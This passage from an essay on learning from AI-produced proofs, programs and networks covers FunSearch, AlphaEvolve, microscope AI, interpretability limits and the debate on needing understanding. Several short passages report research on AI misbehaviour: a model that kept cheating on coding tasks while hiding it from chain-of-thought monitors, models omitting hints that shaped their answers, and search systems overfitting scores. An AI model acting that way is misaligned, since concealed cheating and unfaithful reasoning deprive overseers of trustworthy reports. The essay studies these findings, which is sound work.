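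The strongest argument for publishing quickly is that other people may understand a proof sooner than its authors do. Lei and Ren could start on the Navier–Stokes proof because OpenAI had released the manuscript, although it was badly written. Mathematicians whose theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis also benefit as soon as they can rely on it. Under Tao's rule, both groups would have to wait until the authors could explain their work.

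Rushing to publish also causes problems. Buckmaster described one of the papers that he and Alpöge hurried out in September as "AI slop". If the first proof gets all the credit, few people will want to spend years producing a second one that others can follow. Tao's proposal to reward digestion would address that lack of incentive even if authors ignored his advice to wait.

How much others gain from early publication also depends on what is released. In the Riemann case, Alpöge published the complete Lean code and was open about the parts he did not understand, but 17 million lines of untidy code are a poor starting point for finding ideas. OpenAI has a written proof of Yang–Mills existence that would probably be easier to study, but mathematicians cannot begin until the company publishes it.

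## Proposals for learning from systems that know more than people

Understanding a finished proof is slow, and it may get slower if future systems use ideas that are new to mathematicians. Researchers have proposed four ways to make more capable systems easier to learn from: examining what a network has learned instead of deploying it, searching for short programs instead of answers, training models to write solutions that others can check, and having models teach people. Of these, program search has the best record so far.

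### Reading a network instead of deploying it

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of conversations with Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human-level abilities.) One of Olah's ideas was microscope AI, in which developers would train a network only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to everything the network had implicitly learned about language, instead of producing translations.

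The argument for safety is that a microscope takes no actions. An agent, which chooses and carries out actions itself, can do damage if it has learned the wrong goal. With a microscope, people can check a finding before they use it, though they can still misread the network or use what they learn to do harm.

Olah's proposal depends on a guess about how readable networks become as they improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Larger ones are harder, in his view because they still lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Still better ones have clearer concepts. For example, he found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until networks reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would stay clear but become alien to people. Hubinger thought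 that people with AI assistance might still be able to read networks beyond that point.

Two image networks are weak evidence for such a general claim. AlphaZero fits the claim's last part, since the grandmasters may have learned ideas from its network that nobody could put into words. The transformer that predicted orbits fits less well, because it was very accurate but yielded no compact law.

The main objection is that reading a network may be too slow to compete with simply using it. Olah largely agreed. He thought patient researchers could translate a whole network into code that people understand, but the code might be as long as the core of an operating system. He replied that developers with very good tools and a strong lead over their rivals might manage with microscopes for quite some time.

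Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar race in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the company had found at most 3% of them. He would bet on a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but thinks extremely powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

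An incomplete reading of a model is a bigger problem for safety than for science, because an inspector fails by missing even one dangerous feature, whereas one new mechanism is enough for a biologist to succeed. But people who want to use a model as a microscope instead of an agent need to extract nearly everything the agent would have used.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say scientists can already do microscope AI in limited forms. Besides the grandmaster study, they cite a network trained on defendants' photographs and judges' decisions, which researchers used to study how facial features affect judgments. In another case, researchers analysed a network and found previously unknown features of cells' appearance that help predict which proteins immune cells produce. Networks can find complicated patterns in large, mixed datasets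 that conventional statistics would miss.

Most scientists still cannot use the method, because it requires expertise in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a new pattern. Sharkey and colleagues think automation may change this. They also report a complaint that interpretability researchers often don't compare their tools with simpler alternatives. For microscope AI, a fair comparison would be to give the same data to a good statistician. Their examples support Olah's claim about knowledge but do not test his claim about competition, because none involved using a microscope in place of an agent.

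### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Another approach is to look for an artefact that is readable from the start. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which searches for programs that produce solutions. A person supplies code that scores any solution, along with a program in which one function is left to be improved. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

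1. It picks two existing versions of the function, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. A language model writes the next version in the series.
3. The system runs the new version and scores the result.
4. It discards versions that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and keeps the rest for later prompts.

FunSearch can work even if most of the language model's programs are wrong, because the scoring code rejects them. The main results took about a million attempts each. To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch evolves several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those with a good program from a surviving population.

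The researchers tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position. Sums of 3 and 6 also count as zero. For *n* = 2, the lists (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. Adding (2, 2) would mean it was no longer a cap set, because (0, 0) + (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3). Mathematicians want to know how large cap sets can be, and have exact answers only up to *n* = 6.

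The supplied program added lists one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden trio. FunSearch only had to improve the priority function. For *n* = 8, it found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known, though only four of 140 runs succeeded. The priority function checked whether the same number appeared at matching distances from the two ends of a list. This helped the researchers simplify the code by hand into an explicit construction.

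Mathematicians also study how fast cap sets grow, using the capacity

C = sup<sub>n</sub> c<sub>n</sub><sup>1/n</sup>

where c<sub>n</sub> is the size of the largest cap set for lists of length *n*, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of these values exceeds. The new set shows only that *C* is at least 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.181, which is less than the 2.2180 already proved. To beat that figure, the researchers had FunSearch look for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

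| Admissible set | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Previous best | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, length 12 | 2.2184 |
| Symmetric, length 15 | 2.2195 |
| Symmetric, length 24 | 2.2202 |

The researchers found the two symmetric sets by reading the code. The function for length 12 treated the positions in four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the whole set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to search only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which are far fewer, so it could handle longer lists. Krenn's group had also used what it learned from a first design to restrict its search, but it removed components, whereas the FunSearch team added a rule.

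People therefore recovered a principle and, with the program's help, used it to get a result that the original search had not reached. The principle does not explain why symmetry should produce good sets. FunSearch favours symmetric solutions because shorter programs can describe them, so the symmetry may partly reflect the search method. The resulting lower bound is still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

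FunSearch's rule for packing items into bins is easier to teach. The standard "best fit" method puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's programs usually do this only if the item would nearly fill the bin. Otherwise they choose a bin with more space, and this avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill. On the largest simulated problems, one such program used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

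The main objection is that many problems have no short solution, or no score that rises gradually as solutions improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept this limit and give theorem proving as an example, because it was unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite a file of hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved one function of up to 10–20 lines. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

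These gains made the programs harder to read. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", the evolved program searches for a solution, typically for a fixed time such as 100 seconds, rather than describing one. Each new program starts from the best solution so far, so the final solution may come from a chain of specialised programs that are hard to interpret. People can still study the solution. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the study, wrote a paper inspired by a search-mode solution to the arithmetic Kakeya problem.

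In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for every size of a problem, much as meta-design does for quantum experiments. This is harder, but AlphaEvolve's construction for another problem, on Nikodym sets, inspired a second paper by Tao. In a third case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think system proved it correct and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. A general formula gives mathematicians more to work with than a list of examples, even if machines have already proved it.

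People still have to choose what to search for. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The experts may have been learning about their own problem during that time, since a search that exploits a loophole reveals a requirement nobody had written down.

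Researchers outside Google have built similar systems. One of them, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four other systems to see where the improvements came from. The most common edits adjusted numbers. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to help. About 30% of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search.

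On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically became a third longer, while the number of numerical constants in it grew by 70%. Some of the content of such a program is therefore tuning rather than ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues also built a tool that removes parts of a program or retunes its constants, then scores it again.

A high score can also be misleading. When the researchers rescored solutions to programming-contest problems on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, so their apparent progress did not carry over. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. Anyone who wants to learn from such a program should run it on new cases before trying to explain it.

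### Training models to be checkable

Olah also suggested using interpretability tools during training to reward a network for reaching its answer in an understandable way, much as teachers give marks for showing the working. He acknowledged the danger that the network would learn to look transparent without being so.

OpenAI tested a version of this idea on written solutions to school maths problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In some rounds they rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, which pushed the prover towards solutions whose correctness was easy to see. People given little time also became better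 at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a judge.

The prover trained to write clearly solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, but people found its solutions easier to check. This training also requires problems with known answers, which scientists lack at the edge of their field. Supporters can reply that a habit of clear writing might carry over from solved problems to unsolved ones, just as solutions written to be clear to a small verifier were also clearer to people. Such a carry-over would be much harder to test on problems beyond human ability.

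Later work at OpenAI showed that Olah's worry was justified. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Rewarding solutions that a reader can check for mistakes is safer than rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

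The intended reader may be an AI agent rather than a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a search for predictive models that AI agents can interpret, with language models as the judges. Predictive models that scored well also tended to be more useful to agents in later work. But the study leaves open whether people can read them, and an agent may have no trouble with a formula that is too long for a person to remember.

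### Models as teachers

The remaining proposal is for the model to teach what it knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model hold a long conversation with a person, keep track of what the person knows, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. The person should gradually get better at predicting the model. The grandmaster study, which Been Kim also worked on, taught with fixed puzzles. Under the new proposal, a chess model could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

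A teacher also needs words for ideas that people have never named. Kim and colleagues point to a method called neologism learning, which adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for one of the model's concepts. For example, a new word could stand for what the model counts as a good answer, which may differ from what people count as one. People can then use the word in questions and ask the model for examples. Names would have given the grandmasters a way to discuss ideas that they had seen only in puzzles, although a name does not explain a concept.

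The model might deceive its students, and Kim and colleagues concede that their method would then probably be the wrong tool. They also concede that inspecting the model directly suits high-stakes safety work better. In mid-2025, they saw a chance to learn from models that were still mostly cooperative. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers switch off or amplify parts of it, so that it has to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers can see. Their examples of both kinds of teaching are hypothetical.

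*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes making human understanding a requirement of the whole system. Developers would specify who needs to understand what, and why, before building the system. In one design, the AI finishes its work at full speed while people reconstruct the result separately, on their own schedule and budget. Another pairs a complex model with a simpler one built for explanation. The system would record evidence that a result is correct separately from evidence that anyone understands it.

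This approach would suit mathematicians who have a Lean proof they cannot explain. It also avoids the usual objection to requiring understanding, which is that it slows the machine down. But as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, people can postpone learning indefinitely once the result is in use, so someone has to be responsible for finishing it. Zhu and colleagues have examined their designs in only two imagined cases and have not measured whether anyone learns more.

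### Whether the explanation is true

Even an honest model may be unable to explain correctly how it reached an answer. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to a native speaker who uses grammar correctly but cannot state the rules. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a clear case in one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

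In another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse.

People can learn a correct theory from a model's explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The school method is a good account of addition even if the model adds in another way, and a mathematician can learn from a valid proof however the model found it. The match between the explanation and the model's computation matters more when people have no separate way to check the explanation. A biologist who asks why a model predicts that a mutation is harmful may get a textbook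 mechanism that played no part in the prediction, and so not learn about the new pattern the model used.

Readers may also overestimate what they have learned. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test, or forget that the tools reflect a particular point of view. A fluent AI teacher could make people overestimate their understanding even more, because following a clear explanation can feel like understanding the subject.

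### Testing the learner without the teacher

Neither students nor the model that taught them should judge the students' progress. Kim and colleagues suggest asking students to predict how a machine's concept applies to new examples. Researchers can read the correct answers from the network itself, so the test does not depend on the model's explanations.

The examples have to be chosen carefully. Suppose a model prefers answers written in flowery language, but a student has concluded that it prefers long ones:

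| Answer | Model's rating | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and flowery | High | High |
| Short and plain | Low | Low |
| Short and flowery | High | Low |
| Long and plain | Low | High |

If 90% of the test answers came from the first two rows, the student would score 90% with the wrong theory. Researchers should therefore include many test cases where the new concept and the nearest familiar idea give different answers.

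Students should also take the test without AI help. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted AI assistance, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped them learn. Barman and colleagues recommend tests before and after, which would help measure the gain. A comparison group could study the same examples without the explanations to show whether the explanations added anything.

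Correctly predicting a model's output does not show that the model is right about the world. In one case that Zhu and colleagues imagine, an energy-storage material slowly degrades, and two explanations fit all the existing measurements. To show that they understand both explanations, scientists would have to devise an experiment for which the two predict different results. They could then run it to find out which explanation is right, without relying on the AI.

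## What the cases share and where recovery stops

The table puts the four questions to every case, as things stood in late November 2026.

| Case | Does it work? | Can people explain it? | General principle? | Used for something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Yes, on one part of one chip | Mostly | No | No |
| Princeton radio chips | Yes, some built and measured | Only by calculation | No | No |
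| Quantum optics experiments | Yes, mostly in calculations | Yes | Path identity, graphs | Yes, an experiment and theorems |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | In simulations | 3 of 50 | A wider use of optical springs | Not yet |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Yes | Move by move | Not in words | Not tested |
| Go programs | Yes | Not studied | Not stated | Probably, better original moves |
| Protein and genome models | Yes, for familiar kinds of sequence | Partly | Nothing new confirmed | No |
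| Alzheimer's blood test | In small samples | Partly | Fragment length as a possible sign | A simpler test |
| Antibiotic networks | Yes, including in mice | Partly | Active substructures | Helped to choose compounds |
| Graph network for orbits | Yes | Yes | Newton's law, already known | Better estimates of masses |
| Transformer for orbits | Yes, for ordinary orbits | No | No | No |
| Unit distance proof | Yes | Yes | Fixed primes, growing fields | Yes, another conjecture |
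| Forced Navier–Stokes proof | Lean accepts the code | In outline | Perhaps | Not yet |
| Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs | Lean accepts the code | No | No | No |
| FunSearch's cap sets | Yes | Yes | A symmetry | Yes, a better bound |

### What the successes have in common

Only the quantum optics experiments, the unit distance proof and the cap sets get a clear yes to all four questions. In each case, the main idea fits into a sentence or two. Researchers could also change the artefact, or the search that produced it, to see what mattered. Krenn's group removed components, Sawin cut the number of primes to one, and the FunSearch team restricted the search to symmetric sets. The researchers in all three cases had related examples to compare and already knew most of the ideas they needed.

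The failures show that some of these advantages are not enough without the others. Thompson and Layzell could disable any cell of the tone detector and compare the circuit with its ancestors, but they did not know which physical effect stored the length of a pulse. The Princeton engineers know all the relevant physics and can generate as many layouts as they like. But nobody has found a short description of what the good layouts share, though it isn't clear that anyone has tried hard to find one.

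Prior knowledge may matter most, since it played a part in every success and in all three detectors that people have explained. But this pattern is partly due to selection, because people recognise what they already know. In these cases, nobody has recovered a theory built from concepts entirely new to them. AlphaZero's chess ideas come closest, but nobody can state them properly. The successes are therefore good evidence that people can recover new combinations of familiar ideas, but weak evidence about whether they can recover theories built from entirely new concepts.

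### Results that may have no short explanation

People might fail to find a short explanation because there isn't one. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, makes this precise. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a program only has to print "01" half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>n − 10</sup> programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by such a program.

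Although most long strings have no shorter description, nobody can prove this about a particular one. Suppose someone could prove from a set of axioms that the shortest description of some string is more than a billion bits long. Then a program could go through every proof from those axioms in order, stop at the first one that proves this about a string, and print that string. The program would be far shorter than a billion bits, and it would itself describe the string, which contradicts the proof. So if the axioms are sound, no such proof exists.

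Complexity in this sense is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand, because it ignores how long the program takes to run. A Princeton chip pattern takes 144 bits to write down, but engineers can't predict what it will do. Similarly, a short program can find a proof of any provable theorem by trying every possible proof. Gowers's hint measure avoids this problem by also counting running time.

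The length of the shortest proof is a better guide for theorems, and some short theorems have only enormous proofs. If a formula limited the length of the shortest proof by the length of the theorem, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. For a given theorem and set of axioms, a computer could in principle rule out a shorter proof by checking every candidate, but there are usually far too many. Even if it did, adding a new axiom might make a short proof possible.

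The four-colour theorem still has no known short proof. It states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of a long list of arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in it.

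According to *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four-colour theorem or merely shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both that strategy and the program. The proof is a partial explanation, because people can see why the theorem follows from the list of configurations but have to trust the computer about the list itself.

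By modern standards the list is short. Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, describe it as a rather small set of cases and discuss a result with billions. They introduce the method with a puzzle: colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c all have the same colour. There are 512 colourings, but a short argument rules them all out. Swapping the colours makes no difference, so suppose that 1 is blue:

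| Also suppose | Colours that must follow | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 is blue | 2 red, 4 red, 6 blue, 7 red, 9 red | 2 + 7 = 9, all red |
| 3 is red and 5 is blue | 4 red, 6 red, 2 blue, 7 red | 3 + 4 = 7, all red |
| 3 and 5 are red | 2 blue, 8 blue, 6 red, 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9, all red |

The Pythagorean triples problem is the same question for a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup>. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their program split the problem into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, although a 68-gigabyte file is enough to reconstruct it. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human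 point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

The result is not in much doubt. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), researchers rebuilt the proof and checked all million cases with formally verified software, using 2,608 days of processor time. But nobody can say what is special about 7,825. It is the longest side of seven Pythagorean triangles, and the post *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) finds nothing about them that would explain why the colouring fails at that number. The post suggests thinking of 7,825 as a tipping point.

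There may be little to explain about the exact number beyond the triangles eventually becoming too crowded. The existence of a limit is a better candidate for a short proof. Issai Schur found such a proof long ago for sums of the form a + b = c, and it works for any number of colours. In 2017, Heule and Kullmann knew of no ordinary proof for Pythagorean triples, and thought people might never learn whether there is a limit with three colours. Three colours are enough for the numbers up to ten million.

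### Many explanations for one network

Even when a short explanation exists, several incompatible ones may fit the evidence equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with neural networks small enough for a computer to examine almost every possible explanation.

One of their networks had two layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits, which in this field means parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest. Then they tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. An invented example shows why a unit can have more than one interpretation:

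| Inputs | Unit's activation | Counting anything above 0.25 as 1 | Counting anything above 0.75 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one, and the activations fit both readings.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for units whose activations matched the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

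As the number of units in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because each task had fewer spare units. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a smaller example to show what can help. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting A shows that B is enough, and deleting B shows that A is enough. Each explanation is as simple as possible but leaves out half of the mechanism. The solution is to set the input to 0 and force each unit to 1 in turn. The output changes to 1 each time, so both units must be connected to it. In a large network, it is hard to know which of a huge number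 of such experiments to try.

Language models seem to have the same problem, though researchers disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input text produced different but interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

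Non-uniqueness matters most to someone who needs to know how a particular network works, such as a safety inspector. A scientist who uses a network to learn about nature can also choose between explanations by testing their predictions about the world. Newton's law is correct whichever units of the graph network helped to compute it. If two theories always make the same predictions, scientists can use both. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motion.

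### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Researchers may also collect many correct facts about an artefact and still miss how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that recorded every signal, and they applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

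"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first reports an experiment in which transistors in a simulated microprocessor were disabled one at a time to see whether three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, would still start. All three started in 1,565 cases, and none did in 1,560. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specialised for it. They perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which that game happened to require during start-up and the others did not.

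Other methods gave results that were just as easy to misread. A few transistors had activity that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation.

Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction, and for *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the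 chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but the matches did not reveal what the chip was doing with the data.

None of the methods produced anything close to the explanation an electrical engineering student can give. The student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using the registers and arithmetic unit, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction.

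The experiment is a warning to people who study trained networks. Like the pattern that matched the clock, a sparse autoencoder feature that matches a biological label shows that the information is in the model, but not what the model does with it. *A dynamical perspective* draws a similar lesson for biologists who measure gene activity in single cells and often still lack a satisfying account of how the genes control one another.

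But the methods Jonas and Kording used needed better experiments and a good guess about what to look for, so their study does not show that such methods are useless. They ran complicated programs and looked only at start-up, and they say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Thompson and Layzell used this simpler kind of test when they gave the tone detector single pulses. Someone who already understood binary arithmetic could also have looked for the parts of Jonas and Kording's chip that add numbers.

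Jonas and Kording recommend trying out methods on artefacts that people already understand, much as Vafa and colleagues did with planetary orbits.

### Slow or impossible

Limited human attention may slow recovery without preventing it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of code. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working years to read it, but a hundred people sharing the work could finish in about a month. At 1,000 characters a minute, reading the 200-terabyte proof would take about 380,000 years without a break. Nobody will ever read that proof, though people might find another one.

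Reading every line of either proof would not be enough to understand it, and may not be necessary. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but pressure and temperature summarise what the molecules do well enough for most purposes, and they are useful because they leave out so much detail. Recovery is impossible only if every summary people can manage leaves out something essential.

People may also lack the concepts they need. Boge and de Regt describe a network that correctly identified a picture of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon, with even more confidence, after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. The network was evidently using patterns that people don't notice.

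However, lacking a concept is different from being unable to acquire it. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that scientists often make complicated things manageable by naming them. For example, Bessel functions solve equations that keep turning up in physics, and having a name for them lets physicists treat them as a single object. Similarly, Copernicus made Kepler's laws possible by describing the planets from the sun's position.

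A long failure can't prove that recovery is impossible. Krenn's group spent half a year on some detector designs without understanding them, but decades passed between the Rochester experiment and the discovery of what else path identity could do. One practical test is whether people's predictions about an artefact improve as they study it. The work is worth continuing if they do, even if it is slow. If the predictions stay no better than guesses, people may need a new idea, which more reading probably won't provide.

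### Theories from far more capable systems

The systems in all of these cases are better than people at some narrow task, or work with mathematics people invented. Researchers disagree about what will happen when a system is far more generally capable than people.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears that science will end up with theories that predict experiments extremely accurately but that no human can understand. He compares this to chess, where even the strongest grandmasters sometimes can't explain an engine's move but trust it because the engine wins. He accepts that people have always simplified difficult theories for outsiders, but he worries that future theories may be built on intermediate ideas that no human chose, so that even experts could not argue about them, extend them or tell when they would fail.

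Yu and Jia (2025) expect something similar in mathematics, a crisis caused by proofs too large for people to read. They propose a rule that every proof must have at least one version that people can understand with limited resources, along with a measure of how far this version departs from the original. As a standard for publication, the rule could encourage mathematicians to digest proofs, but it can't guarantee that an understandable version exists. If a theorem has only enormous proofs, mathematicians would have to either exclude a true result or accept a version that leaves out most of the argument.

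On the more optimistic view, people can learn any theory in stages. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that a complex explanation is still an explanation if it is made of simpler ones. People learn to operate a nuclear reactor or assemble an aircraft this way, though both take a lot of expertise. A first stage can also be less accurate. Galileo's law that everything falls with the same acceleration describes a falling feather badly, but it captured a basic principle, and physicists could add air resistance later.

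This is too strong as a general claim, because the Pythagorean triples proof consists entirely of simple steps. Anyone could learn to check one step in an afternoon, and checking more would teach them nothing new. A teachable theory needs a manageable number of stages, each worth knowing for its own sake. Aircraft meet this condition because engineers divided them into wings, engines and controls. Nothing in Thompson's evolutionary search favoured dividing the circuit like that, and the same might be true of a far more capable system.

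Jeannot's chess comparison is less pessimistic than it sounds, because professional Go players improved after studying programs they could not fully explain. Those programs offered only moves and estimates, and a far more capable system might also be a far better teacher. The underlying disagreement is whether the best theories of the world divide into meaningful parts. Existing cases can't settle this, and the answer may differ from theory to theory.

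### Whether people still need to understand

People could use a theory that nobody understands if it were reliable. According to Heidari and Mohseni, Ortmann argued in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025 that relying on AI requires only that it be reliable. Scientists already trust results they can't check, because they trust the experts who produced them.

Heule and Kullmann take a similar position in mathematics, saying that results like theirs are meaningful whether or not people can understand them. The same methods can prove that a computer chip has no design faults, and someone who depends on the chip mainly needs the answer to be right. Still, Heule says in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that a shorter proof would have been preferable. Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) reports that people have called his proofs "disgusting",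 but also that the proofs go beyond what any human can do.

Heidari and Mohseni take the opposite side and deliberately assume that AI does science more accurately and efficiently than people. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on the oracle could not carry on if it disappeared. They argue that science should aim for understanding that a community shares and passes on to new members. Understanding is valuable in itself, it helps people notice and correct failures, and people can't really decide how to use something they can't question.

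Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that when scientists trust an expert, at least one person understands the result and can answer questions about it. If nobody understands an AI's result, nobody can answer those questions. Scientists can question a language model, but its answers may not describe how it reached the result. Heidari and Mohseni concede that the argument about noticing failures would be somewhat weaker if people could independently confirm that an AI was reliable and shared their aims.

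For now, that argument is the most persuasive of the three, because reliability in past tests is weak evidence of reliability in new conditions. The tone detector worked perfectly until Thompson warmed the chip, and a partial explanation, not more testing, showed that sudden failures were unlikely. The argument is weaker for a result like the Pythagorean triples theorem, which will remain true.

The strongest objection to insisting on understanding is that if AI could find a cure years earlier without explaining it, people would die waiting for the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni agree that doctors should use such a cure, just as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and still use lithium in the same way. Heidari and Mohseni propose recording the cure as "verified" but not yet "understood" and continuing to study it. Anyone who relied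 on the finding in a later argument would have to say so. They admit that this work still takes money and people away from the search for new results.

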